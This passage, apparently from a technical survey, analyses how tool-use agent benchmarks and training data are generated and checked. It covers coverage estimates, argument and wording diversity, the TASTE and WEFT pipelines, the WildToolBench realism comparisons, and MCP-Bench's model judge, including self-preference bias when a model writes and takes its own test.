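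A different approach estimates the total from how often the builder sees the same thing twice. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species live in an area, including those they haven't found, and *AgentAssay* applies it to the paths that agents take. If d is the number of different sequences observed, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice,

estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

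Many one-off sightings suggest that many more sequences remain unseen. In the vet's original four tasks, one sequence occurs twice and two occur once, so the estimated total is 3 + 4/2 = 5 sequences, and the tasks cover 60% of them. In small sets, measured coverage can fall even when the set improves. Adding a fifth task with a new sequence raises the estimate to 4 + 9/2 = 8.5 and lowers coverage to 47%. The formula also assumes that repeats arise by chance, but many builders remove near-duplicates or prompt the generator to avoid them, as Qin and colleagues did when they told ChatGPT to share as few APIs as possible between requests. This leaves few or no sequences that occur twice, so the estimate becomes very large or undefined.

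The denominator of a coverage score is exact only if someone has already written down which links are allowed. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) uses systems in which developers specify which agents exist, which tools each may or may not use, and which agents can hand work to others. The specifications for its benchmarks, which contain 49 agents and 47 tools, yield 403 items to test. This number is manageable, but it counts single links, such as one agent's access to one tool, and doesn't measure whether the tests combine several tools in useful ways.

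### How much of a catalogue do tasks use?

*LiveMCPBench* reports a count for hand-written tasks, which is rare. Three computer science students explored a catalogue of 70 MCP servers, proposed everyday tasks, and completed each one, noting the tools they used. They were told to avoid tasks that a single tool could complete. Three other students checked the proposals and merged similar ones, reducing 300 candidates to 95 tasks.

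The annotators' solutions used 55 of the 70 servers (79%) but only 150 of the 527 tools (28%). They must have covered a far smaller share of tool pairs. The full catalogue has 138,601 pairs, and the 150 tools used form 11,175, so the solutions would cover only about 8% of pairs even if every one of those tools had appeared with every other. If each solution used four tools, the tasks would cover at most 570 pairs, or 0.4%.

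According to the paper, some tools go unused because many servers include noisy or redundant ones that the tasks don't need. This is plausible, since a catalogue may contain several search engines when a user needs only one. In that case, the tasks exercise a larger share of the catalogue's functions than 28%. But the paper doesn't count the redundant tools, so some of the 377 unused tools may do useful things that no task requires.

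The 28% is also based on what the annotators did, which may differ from what the tasks require. Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of 0.99 tools per task, and the model judge passed 41% of its attempts. Either some tasks need fewer tools than the annotators used, or the judge accepted answers that the agent hadn't properly obtained.

Generators can miss tools as well. Karumuri and colleagues' scenarios used every tool on six servers but only 36 of the 64 tools on the Adobe Illustrator server, the largest of the seven. The Illustrator scenarios contain roughly 100 tool uses, enough to cover all 64 tools, but the generator chose some tools repeatedly.

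### Argument values

None of the measures so far captures the variety of inputs, so they would stay the same if every request to the vet were about Biscuit. *AgentAssay* measures this variety by counting how many extreme values, such as zero, a negative number or an empty list, the tests have tried for each parameter. This works better for a parameter like the number of guests than for one like the city, which has no smallest or largest value.

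Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) generated 1,793 training examples designed to vary in both values and wording for *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*. They were concerned that an unguided generator keeps choosing popular values, such as Apple's stock symbol, so a model's ability to handle less common ones goes untested.

Their method is solution-first. It begins by grouping similar parameters from different functions, so that a hotel's `destination` and a weather service's `city` share one record of the values already used. To fill a parameter, a language model lists 25 possible values. A program picks five of these at random as candidates and temporarily adds the other 20 to the record. It then chooses the candidate that adds the most variety to the enlarged record. For example, New York and London might otherwise count as a varied start,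 but the extra 20 values make the program more likely to choose Nairobi.

The measure of variety is again an entropy, this time over clusters of similar values:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in cluster i

For 20 values, the maximum is log₂ 20 = 4.32, reached when no two values are alike. Greenstein and colleagues compared their values with those in ToolACE and APIGen, two earlier sets of generated training data with about 20,000 and 60,000 examples. They took 20 values of each type from an existing set and generated new ones for the same function calls. The new values reached the maximum for every type, which is unsurprising because the program had selected values by this measure. ToolACE averaged 3.40 and APIGen 3.84.

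They therefore added a second measure, based on how poorly a list of values compresses, since repetition makes a list easier to compress. The new data also scored higher on this measure on average, but not for currencies. Half of the 20 currency values from ToolACE are "USD", while the 20 new ones are all different, so the new values have higher entropy (4.32 against 2.46). Yet ToolACE has the higher compression score (0.36 against 0.29). A mixture of formats raises this score, even when half the values are the same. This probably explains the result, because ToolACE includes entries such as "AUD to CAD" and "Bitcoin", whereas the new values are nearly all three-letter codes.

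Neither measure accounts for whether a value works. The new data include email addresses and social media names that a model made up, and a lookup tool would reject most of them. This matters more for a benchmark that runs tool calls than for training a model to write them.

### Wording

Once the call is fixed, the language model writes five possible requests in each of five rounds. A model judge removes those that don't match the call. A program ranks the rest on eight measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, and combines the rankings. After each round, the language model gets feedback on which requests failed and which added variety.

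Greenstein and colleagues tested the result on four measures that the program had not used. They first had a model reword ToolACE's requests to make them more varied. Entropy depends on the number of requests, so they used a smaller sample of the new data for the comparison with the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL).

| Measure | New data (1,793) | ToolACE, reworded (1,793) | APIGen (1,793) | New data (1,240) | BFCL (1,240) |
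|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random words differ | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Average difference in sentence structure | 23.4 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 21.0 |
| Entropy over clusters of meaning | 10.77 | 10.80 | 10.67 | 10.25 | 10.07 |
| Average distance from the central meaning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The new data do better on every measure except entropy in the comparison with ToolACE. Most of the differences are small, and the clearest gain is in sentence structure. The entropies are all close to their maximums of 10.81 and 10.28, so entropy barely distinguishes the sets.

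Varying the wording of a request can also add questions that the tools can't answer. Greenstein and colleagues give five requests for the same call, which looks up the salary of a software engineer in Melbourne. The requests range from 10 to 42 words, and the speakers include a career adviser and a city planner. One also asks about the "general sentiment among current employees", which a salary figure doesn't show.

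To check for such faults, people rated 100 examples from each set on four of the criteria that Iskander and colleagues had used. The new data passed 87% of these checks on average, compared with 90% for ToolACE and 80% for APIGen. The extra variety therefore seems to have lowered quality only a little, if at all. But with an average of 87% over four criteria, between 13% and 52% of the examples have at least one fault.

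### Does variety help a trained model?

Greenstein and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on equally large samples of each set and tested the three models on part of the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Type of test | New data | ToolACE | APIGen | No extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function available | 82.0% | 78.3% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Choose one of several functions | 91.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 53.0% |
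| Several calls to one function | 82.0% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 48.5% |
| Several calls, several functions | 80.0% | 55.0% | 83.5% | 34.5% |
| No suitable function | 92.9% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Overall | 85.2% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 38.3% |

The overall gain of more than seven points is substantial, and the model trained on the new data also did about four points better than its rivals on test data from ToolACE and APIGen. It is less clear that variety caused the gain, because the training sets also differ in other ways. For example, the new examples include unsuitable functions chosen to resemble the right one, which helps the model learn to choose between functions. A cleaner test would compare a model trained on the full method's output with one trained on data from the same method without the variety steps. Greenstein and colleagues compared the variety of requests written in one round and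 in five, but didn't train models on the two versions.

The gain also disappears on the 200 tests that need calls to several functions, where the APIGen model got seven more right. The method does less for such requests because it seeks varied values for only one function in each. When Greenstein and colleagues tried to vary the values for every function, the combinations too often became implausible.

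## Can tasks be generated to widen coverage?

A builder can use coverage measures to steer generation as well as to assess a finished set. Keren and colleagues do this with TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution), which samples varied tool sequences and builds a task around each one. They used it to make τᶜ-Bench, which has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, the same numbers as τ²-Bench. Mao and colleagues built WEFT to train agents rather than test them. It spans thousands of MCP servers and is designed to use as many of each server's tools as possible.

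ToolGrad runs each call before adding it to a chain. TASTE starts each sequence with only a list of tool names, so it first has to find lists that make sense.

### Two tables of counts

TASTE chooses each tool with a trigram model, which takes account of only the two tools before it. An ordinary trigram model counts how often each tool follows each pair in good examples. TASTE also keeps a second table, with counts from bad examples. For a candidate tool t,

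S⁺(t) = (C⁺(t) + λ) / (ΣC⁺ + Nλ)

P(t) ∝ (S⁺(t) / S⁻(t)ʷ)ᵀ

C⁺(t) is the number of times t has followed the current pair in plausible sequences, ΣC⁺ is the total over all tools, and N is the number of tools. S⁻ is the same fraction for implausible sequences. λ is 0.1 and keeps unseen tools from scoring zero. The weight w, set to 1 here, controls how much the implausible sequences count. The denominators are the same for every tool, so they cancel when the program compares tools.

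Take the vet's practice with six tools, and suppose that a sequence has begun with `find_pet` and `find_slot`. With these made-up counts and T = 1, the probabilities for the next tool are:

| Next tool | C⁺ | C⁻ | (C⁺ + 0.1) / (C⁻ + 0.1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `book_visit` | 8 | 1 | 7.36 | 69.2% |
| `send_message` | 2 | 1 | 1.91 | 17.9% |
| `get_bill` | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 9.4% |
| `cancel_visit` | 1 | 4 | 0.27 | 2.5% |
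| `find_pet` | 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| `find_slot` | 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

With the plausible counts alone, `cancel_visit` would have a probability of 9.5% and `get_bill` 0.9%. Adding the second table roughly reverses these probabilities. A tool that has never followed this pair is now more likely to be chosen than one that has followed it and mostly failed, so the sampler keeps trying new combinations.

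The exponent T starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training. In the formula as printed, a high T narrows the choice, so `book_visit` would have a probability of 98% at T = 3. The sampler therefore favours familiar sequences at first and explores more later. Keren and colleagues use T = 1.5 for the final sample, which would give `book_visit` a probability of 84%.

### The plausibility judge

The counts come from a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which receives each sampled sequence with the company's policy and the list of tools. It decides whether a realistic customer conversation could produce those calls in that order. Its instructions include some firm rules, such as that a transfer to a human agent must come last and that no tool may occur three times in a row. Otherwise, it should lean towards accepting unusual sequences.

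If the judge accepts a sequence, every run of three consecutive tools in it goes into the plausible table. If it rejects one, it also identifies the faulty steps. Only the runs that end at those steps go into the implausible table, so one bad step doesn't count against the rest of the sequence. Training starts with the judge's verdicts on the existing τ²-Bench sequences and continues for 3,000 sampling attempts.

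The judge accepted 6.7% of random airline sequences, 16.7% of those from a model that had seen only the existing sequences, and 86.7% of those from the fully trained model. If the last figure also comes from a sample of 30, the true rate could be from about 70% to 95%. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but it measures how well the sampler learned one judge's standards, and people might accept fewer of the sequences.

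The program also draws a length between 1 and 15 before sampling and stops when the sequence reaches it, regardless of where the conversation should end.

### Picking representatives

The trained model produces 2,000 different sequences per domain, far more than the benchmark needs. TASTE groups them using the weighted edit distance and takes one from each group. The method, K-medoids, works like this for a benchmark of K tasks:

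1. Pick K sequences as starting centres, favouring those far from the ones already picked.
2. Assign every other sequence to its nearest centre.
3. In each group, make the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others the new centre, or medoid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop changing.

A medoid is always a real sequence, which is useful because there is no obvious way to average two lists of tools. It is also typical of its group, so the method avoids building a benchmark from unusual sequences. The judge checks each medoid again. If the judge rejects one, the program tries the next most central sequence in the group. If the whole group fails, the program samples a new pool to fill the gap.

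The weights help remove trivial variety. Swapping `find_pet` and `find_slot` at the start of a booking counts as a difference of only 0.66, so both versions would probably end up in the same group and yield one task.

### From a sequence to a task

Gemini 3 Flash then writes a scenario in which a customer has a reason for every call, and fills in the arguments. In response to a second prompt, it creates the database records those arguments refer to. An invented order number is not a problem because the model creates the matching order afterwards.

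One airline task has ten tool calls. The customer, Liam Cohen, moves a delayed flight, asks for a list of all the airports served, adds two bags to another booking, asks about a third route, and claims a $50 certificate for the delay. In this first version, called the base task, the instructions give Cohen the reservation numbers and tell him what to ask for, step by step.

Programs check that the records exist and the calls run, and a model checks the task against the airline's policy. A verifier agent, also based on Gemini 3 Flash, then attempts the task in conversation with the simulated customer. As a hint, it gets the reference calls in shuffled order, with 30% of each call's arguments hidden (rounded up to a whole argument). It must work out the order and get the missing values from the customer or the database. If a task fails, a model tries to repair it, and after repeated failures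 the program switches to another sequence from the same group.

Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on hand-written τ²-Bench tasks. They labelled a task valid if it was unchanged in the corrected version, and invalid if the correction had changed an action or most of the instruction.

| | Valid tasks | Invalid tasks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
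| Retail | 77 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of accepted tasks that are valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks that the verifier accepts. Precision was high partly because most of the tasks were valid, which weakens the paper's conclusion that any task that passes is almost certainly valid. A verifier that accepted everything would have had a precision of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.90 on the retail tasks. The retail figures fit a verifier that accepted 64 of the 77 valid tasks and two of the nine invalid ones. If half of a generator's tasks were invalid, the same verifier would have a precision of about 0.79. The airline result is better, but it included only eight invalid tasks, so the verifier could plausibly accept up to three in ten invalid tasks.

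The finished benchmark has 278 tasks, 15 of which no agent solved. Keren and colleagues inspected those 15 and found them all valid.

### Making the tasks harder

The last step keeps the reference calls and changes the conversation around them. For the calls that change data, Gemini 3 Pro picks from a list of seven tactics, such as having the customer give a wrong value, withhold information or demand something the policy forbids. It then adds decoy records and rewrites the customer's instructions. The customer must eventually give in, so that a careful agent can still finish the task.

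In the harder version of the task, Liam Cohen no longer volunteers any reservation numbers, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, claims a higher membership level, and demands $150 instead of $50. There is also a decoy booking to Newark, but it is less of a trap than it sounds because the instructions tell Cohen to stop the agent if it tries to change the wrong booking.

The hardened task goes through the verifier again. If it keeps failing, the pipeline tries a milder rewrite and finally falls back on the base task. Some resistance from customers is realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench tasks and found that the simulated users pushed back less than the people did when a conversation went wrong.

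Sampling and selection cost about $10 per domain, and writing, checking and hardening cost about $2.50 per task. The total was $725, or $2.61 for each finished task.

### How much wider is the coverage?

The largest gains are in the airline domain, where the type-token ratio rose by 111% and the weighted edit distance by 124%. The table gives each measure for the original tasks and then for τᶜ-Bench.

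| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference solutions** | | | |
| Average length | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Weighted edit distance | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
| **Shortest successful attempts** | | | |
| Average length | 4.68 → 10.64 | 6.58 → 9.19 | 6.60 → 7.64 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.43 → 0.80 | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.55 → 0.77 |
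| Weighted edit distance | 5.20 → 8.34 | 4.18 → 6.70 | 6.63 → 7.05 |

The lower half is the fairer comparison because it counts lookups for both sets. There, the airline gains shrink to 86% and 60%, and the telecom edit distance hardly changes. The figures use the reference solution for any task that no agent solved.

Length explains much of the rise in edit distance, because two sequences of eleven tools can differ in more places than two sequences of three. The distance between reference solutions fell in all three domains when divided by average length, from 1.32 to 0.74 per call in the airline domain. TASTE also selects sequences by edit distance, which partly explains the high values. The type-token ratio is better evidence because TASTE doesn't select for it and longer sequences don't automatically raise it.

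Many of the added calls aren't needed to pass. At least three quarters of the extra airline calls only read data, which doesn't affect the state check. An agent that ignored Cohen's request for a list of airports could still get full credit. Successful attempts were nearly as long as the reference solutions, so agents mostly did make the calls, probably because the customer asked.

A simpler method would be to ask a strong model for varied sequences. Keren and colleagues gave the airline policy, the tools and the original sequences to GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and compared 100 of its sequences with 100 from the trained sampler.

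| | GPT-6 Luna | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Different sequences | 56 | 68 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Weighted edit distance | 3.34 | 3.51 |
| Entropy of tool use (normalized) | 0.904 | 0.865 |

Both methods used the same sequence lengths, which removes the problem above. TASTE's sequences repeat far fewer runs of tools, but GPT-6 Luna's use the individual tools more evenly. Their edit distances are similar. The sequences were probably much shorter than those in τᶜ-Bench, given the small edit distances and many duplicates.

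The comparison also didn't measure whether the sequences were plausible. Drawing tools at random might produce more varied sequences than either method, but nearly all of them would be useless. GPT-6 Luna could still be the better source if a larger share of its sequences were plausible than of TASTE's.

### Did coverage or difficulty lower the scores?

Six agents attempted both the original tasks and τᶜ-Bench. These are the percentages of tasks each agent solved in a single attempt with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer, with the original tasks listed first.

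| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 → 34 | 88 → 44 | 90 → 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 → 21 | 79 → 36 | 35 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 → 49 | 92 → 59 | 55 → 44 |
| Qwen 32B | 50 → 13 | 48 → 27 | 40 → 38 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49 → 41 | 47 → 47 | 53 → 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 64 | 67 → 54 | 81 → 72 |

Every model except Claude was also tested with GPT-5.2 as the customer, and most scores fell there too. The abstract reports that Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, but that comparison mixes two measures. The 0.28 is the share of airline tasks it solved in all three attempts. In single attempts, its lowest score on the new tasks was 0.34.

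The new tasks have different tool sequences, more calls and more difficult customers, so the drop alone doesn't show which of these mattered. Comparing base tasks with hardened ones isolates the effect of the more difficult customers, because both use the same calls. In the airline and retail domains, hardening by Gemini 3 lowered the success rates of two agents by 36% to 55%. Gemini 3 Flash's whole drop in those domains is about the same size, so the new sequences can explain little of it.

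Results from an extension to AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, suggest the same conclusion. AppWorld agents write code and don't talk to a customer. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 base tasks from TASTE's sequences, and Keren and colleagues compared these with hardened versions of the same tasks and with 24 of AppWorld's own tasks.

| Agent | AppWorld's own tasks | Base | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
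| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7% | 84.0% | 54.0% |

The base tasks were easier on average than AppWorld's own, and scores fell only after hardening. Each figure comes from one run on a small set, but every agent lost 24 to 34 points, which is hard to dismiss.

Unfamiliar sequences may still be hard. Within the customer-service domains, agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long reference solutions than on tasks with short ones. The base tasks may hide this difficulty because their instructions spell out each step. Still, the large drops on τᶜ-Bench are evidence that agents struggle with evasive customers and misleading records, but only weak evidence that they struggle with new combinations of tools.

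The same confusion can arise without a deliberate hardening step. In DIVE, each round of research makes the questions harder. Chen and colleagues found that over three rounds, the share of tools the solver used rose from 58.2% to 92.2%, while its pass rate fell. The solver may have tried some of the extra tools only because it was stuck.

### Gemini wrote the test and took it

Gemini 3 Flash judged the sequences, wrote and verified the tasks, and simulated one of the customers. It was also one of the agents tested, and models often do better on tests they write themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote and graded a translation test, and all three models took every test. Averaged over four languages, each model came first on its own test. The bias was smaller when an independent program did the grading.

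τᶜ-Bench compares databases in code, so a lenient grader isn't a concern. Wrong reference solutions are a bigger one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, attributed 67% of the self-bias in generated maths tests, and 80% in language tests, to wrong answers that the same model gave both as author and as test-taker. A Gemini verifier would tend to pass such tasks for the same reason.

The scores seem to show the opposite, since Gemini 3 Flash lost more than most. Yuan and colleagues compare tests of different difficulty by dividing a model's score by the average of K reference models:

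R = K × score / sum of the reference models' scores

With GPT-5.2, Qwen 32B and DeepSeek 3.1 as the reference models, R for Gemini 3 Flash changes as follows:

| Simulated customer | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.38 → 0.99 | 1.41 → 0.99 | 1.82 → 1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.73 → 2.10 | 1.36 → 1.07 | 1.66 → 1.32 |

Gemini's relative score fell in five of the six cases. It may still have had an advantage on the tasks it hardened, because other causes could have outweighed that advantage. Yuan and colleagues found the same drop in models whose scores on the human-written test were inflated because they had seen it during training. τ²-Bench has been public since 2025, so Gemini's original scores may have been inflated too. Another possible cause is that hardening lowers some models' scores more than others'. Keren and colleagues tried both GPT-5.2 and Gemini for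 hardening, and chose Gemini because its versions lowered scores more.

The choice of simulated customer also affects scores. GPT-5.2's airline score fell by 14% with Gemini as the customer and by 41% with GPT-5.2 itself as the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users, and its mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The paper on TASTE gives no error bars, and a single run on 50 airline tasks has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. To measure any advantage for Gemini, other models would have to produce complete versions of the benchmark, as in the translation experiment, and every agent would have to be tested on all of them.

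### WEFT: finding uses for unused tools

TASTE needs an existing domain with a policy, a database and some tasks to start from. WEFT, by Mao and colleagues, generates the software as well. An agent reads public documentation and writes 8,172 working MCP servers with 64,755 tools in total. It then builds a library of small tasks for each server. Each task serves one intention and has a test that runs the task's calls from a fresh starting state and checks the replies and the resulting data.

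A program removes any task whose tool sequence is contained in another's. The tools must occur in the same order, but there can be others in between. It then computes the tool share for the remaining tasks. The vet's four tasks from the previous section would go through these steps:

1. Tasks 1 and 2 have the same sequence (`find_pet`, `find_slot`, `book_visit`), so the program drops task 2.
2. Task 3 has the same three calls followed by `send_message`, so the program drops task 1.
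3. Tasks 3 and 4 remain and use five of the six tools.
4. The generator learns that `cancel_visit` is unused and writes new tasks for it.

The generator also receives the failed tests and the list of redundant tasks. The loop ends when coverage reaches a target, the maximum number of rounds is complete, or no new tasks appear. The paper doesn't give a value for the target or report the coverage the servers reached.

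Removing sequences that are contained in longer ones favours long tasks. A single task that called all six of the vet's tools in a suitable order could contain every other sequence and bring coverage to 100%. The rule that each task should serve a single intention presumably prevents this. The finished library has 41,695 small tasks, about five per server.

WEFT next combines them into larger tasks. A sampler picks servers that could work together, favouring servers and subject areas that earlier tasks have used least, and a model checks that the combination could serve a common business purpose. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) has a similar rule for single tools, giving those it has used least a higher priority as it explores an environment. In WEFT, the chosen servers must also have more small tasks than the large one needs, since some won't fit the story. If k is the number needed and cₘ is the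 number that server m has,

Σcₘ ≥ ρk, with ρ > 1

and the right-hand side rounded up. For example, with ρ = 1.5, a task built from 20 small ones would need servers with at least 30 between them.

An agent links the selected tasks into a graph that records which results feed later steps and which objects must be the same across servers. It then creates the starting data in three rounds. Suppose a task combines the vet's system with a pet insurer's:

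1. **Entities.** The agent creates Biscuit, the owner and an unpaid bill, with matching details in both systems.
2. **Relations.** It connects them, for example by adding an insurance policy that covers the treatment on the bill.
3. **Context.** It adds older bills and other pets as history and distractors.

Every round must preserve the links between the systems and the conditions for success. A final check tests whether the data fit the database format and the task can be completed. Like CrossEnv, which repairs conflicts between services one task at a time, WEFT creates records to suit each task. It produced 11,884 large tasks with a median of 20 steps, and each step can take several tool calls.

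Passing these checks didn't make every task reliable enough for training. Mao and colleagues ran an agent 16 times on each task in a separate batch of 5,000 and compared the scores from the success check with those from a model judge. They kept only the 1,954 tasks on which the two sets of scores were closely enough correlated. Many of the rest may have had faulty checks, but some could have been sound tasks that the agent always passed or always failed, since a correlation can't be calculated when scores are constant.

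### Two coverage targets

WEFT aims to use each server's tools at least once, while TASTE looks for sequences that differ from one another. TASTE does not require every tool to occur, so it could leave out `cancel_visit` if the sampler rarely chose it. WEFT would detect the missing tool, but it would need only one task that used it and would not require the generator to try it in other combinations. WEFT would also keep both orders of `find_pet` and `find_slot`, because neither sequence contains the other, whereas TASTE would probably group them together.

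The choice partly reflects the size of the catalogue. The airline domain has only 14 tools, so nearly all of its variety comes from how they are combined. With 64,755 tools, it is hard to use each one even once. WEFT seeks variety across servers by counting how often it has used each server and subject area, rather than by comparing the resulting sequences.

A benchmark needs to cover both individual tools and combinations of tools, because an agent may fail on a tool that no task includes or on a familiar tool in an unfamiliar combination. The WEFT model with 14 billion parameters scored 67.6% on τ²-Bench, compared with 65.4% for the best rival of the same size. These results don't show how much WEFT's coverage rules help in training, because Mao and colleagues didn't train a version without them.

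## Do generated requests resemble real ones?

Generated requests are usually more complete and orderly than those people write. They tend to supply every value the tools need and list the steps in order. They may also repeat tool names or combine unrelated tasks, as in ToolBench's request for both NBA player details and a Chuck Norris joke.

### What people type

Comparisons with real requests need logs, which mostly belong to the companies that run assistants. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, analysed a large collection of logs to build a benchmark called WildToolBench. They describe three habits of real users:

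- They put several simple requirements into one message.
- They leave out details that the conversation has already made clear.
- They switch between giving tasks, asking follow-up questions, explaining themselves and chatting.

Given the first habit, a request isn't artificial just because it combines tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to find popular films and make a survey slide about them. ToolBench's request for NBA players and a joke is odd because nobody would want both for the same reason.

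Yu and colleagues don't report how common each habit is in the logs, though they cite earlier research in which 80% of users asked follow-up questions and sometimes changed or omitted details. They do compare benchmarks on the second and third habits:

| Benchmark | Details left in earlier messages | Changes in the type of request |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 0% | 0% |
| AnyToolBench | 0% | 0% |
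| Berkeley leaderboard, version 3 | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| WildToolBench | 100% | 100% |

The zeros follow from the format, since a ToolBench task is a single message with no earlier messages to refer to. The 100% figures follow from WildToolBench's design. The table shows what the older benchmarks leave out, but not how closely any of them matches the logs.

A model generated candidate requests for WildToolBench using real user questions as examples, and human experts picked the best and refined them. Reviewers still found the dialogues "too well-organised". In one, the user asks about today's weather in Beijing and then asks the same full question about Shanghai. The experts changed the second question to "How about Shanghai?". Measured data quality rose from 62% to 100% over repeated reviews. Nine people took a month to produce the 1,024 tasks.

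None of the 57 models tested got more than 15% of the dialogues completely right. This score understates how well the models handle single tasks, because each dialogue contains four tasks and all of them must be right. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, solved 61% of the individual tasks, and 0.61⁴ is about 14%, close to its score of 14.5% on whole dialogues.

Gemini 2.0 Thinking solved 78% of the first tasks in a conversation, which can't depend on earlier messages, but only 50% of the fourth tasks. The longer conversations may explain part of the drop. No model asked the user for clarification in more than 52% of the cases that called for it, and many called a tool instead. A benchmark can't measure this weakness if its requests supply every value the tools need.

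### How MCP-Bench tries to sound natural

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, tried to get realistic requests without employing people to rewrite them. They used 28 working MCP servers with 250 tools, for subjects from finance to national parks. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tasks, and the pipeline has four steps:

1. **Find dependencies.** The model receives the tools of one to three servers and looks for chains in which one tool's output feeds another. It may also create links through the story, for example by letting one result decide which tool to use next.
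2. **Write a precise task.** The model builds one task on these dependencies and supplies all the values. It may not refer to outside files or web addresses, and must use relative dates such as "next 7 days".
3. **Filter.** A model scores the task from 1 to 10 for solvability and for usefulness. The pipeline discards tasks below 9 for solvability or 5 for usefulness.
4. **Rewrite.** The model turns the task into a conversational request that hides the tools and steps but keeps the values needed to solve it.

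People also checked that the tasks were realistic and could be carried out. The final set has 56 tasks that use one server, 30 that use two and 18 that use three. Each agent also gets more than 100 tools from ten irrelevant servers.

The cut-off for usefulness is low enough to let through some tasks that score 4 or 5, which the scoring guide defines as "limited practical value, mostly academic exercise". The prompt for the second step also requires "maximum complexity", which conflicts with realism because most people don't try to make their requests complicated.

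### Before and after the rewrite

The rewriting prompt includes this pair to show the model what to do:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Calculate the thermal efficiency and optimize the heat exchanger parameters" | The user has a heat exchanger with 80°C at the inlet, 60°C at the outlet and a flow of 0.5 kg/s. It doesn't seem very efficient, and the user would like to know what is going on and how to improve it. |

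The new version gives a reason for the request and drops the formal instruction. It also contains numbers that the short version lacks, presumably because a full task would already include them.

The request doesn't include enough numbers to work out how efficient the exchanger is. If the fluid is water, it gives up about 42 kilowatts of heat (0.5 × 4.2 × 20), but the agent would also need to know at least the temperature at which the other fluid enters. Although this pair is only an illustration in a prompt, it shows that a request can sound natural and contain exact values but still lack a necessary one.

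The finished requests hide the tool names better than the steps. In one, a user plans a three-day camping trip from San Jose to Yosemite. It runs to more than 200 words, and its parts match the available tools almost one for one:

| What the user wants, in order | Tool that provides it |
|---|---|
| three campgrounds with showers and drinking water | `getCampgrounds` |
| no alerts or closures | `getAlerts` |
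| distance and driving time to each | `maps_distance_matrix` |
| the nearest visitor centre's hours | `getVisitorCenters` |
| turn-by-turn directions | `maps_directions` |
| the elevation of the main campground | `maps_elevation` |
| a three-day weather outlook | `get_weather_forecast_tool` |
| a shop within about five kilometres | `search_nearby` |

A camper might want any of these eight things, but few would ask for all of them at once. The request seems to include the elevation because a tool can supply it. The user also wants campgrounds open "on my dates" but never gives the dates.

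The rewrite introduces its own patterns, and anyone who had read a few of these requests could probably recognise another. The rewrite prompt instructs the model to end with a natural demand for evidence. Five of the printed requests, on subjects from melanoma to news classifiers, include a demand for hard facts, and three of them end with the same two sentences. The prompt also forbids lists and platform names, yet the melanoma request has six bullet points and names ClinVar, a genetics database.

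### A judge that knows more than the agent

MCP-Bench has no target state or fixed answer to compare with. A program checks whether the agent's calls name real tools, fit the input schemas and run without errors. o4-mini judges everything else, scoring six aspects of the attempt, such as how much of the task the agent completed and whether its claims are based on tool results. In the conference version of *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe the final score as the average of four parts: the program's checks and the judge's scores for task completion, tool use and planning.

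The overall scores are easy to misread because they include credit for making valid calls. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.428, but 0.23 of that came from valid calls. GPT-5, the best of the 20 models, scored 0.749, with 0.25 from valid calls. The judge's marks aren't completion rates either. Its instructions say that most attempts should score 4 to 6 out of 10 and that it should start from 4 or 5 unless it has strong evidence for more, so low marks are partly a result of the instructions.

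The judge sees both the conversational request and the precise task, while the agent sees only the request. The judge needs the precise task because a phrase like "how to improve it" could mean almost anything, which leaves nothing definite to grade against. But rewriting the task as a conversational request may drop requirements. If the precise task has ten requirements and the request includes only seven, the judge will score an agent that meets all seven at 70%, penalizing it for three requirements it was never given.

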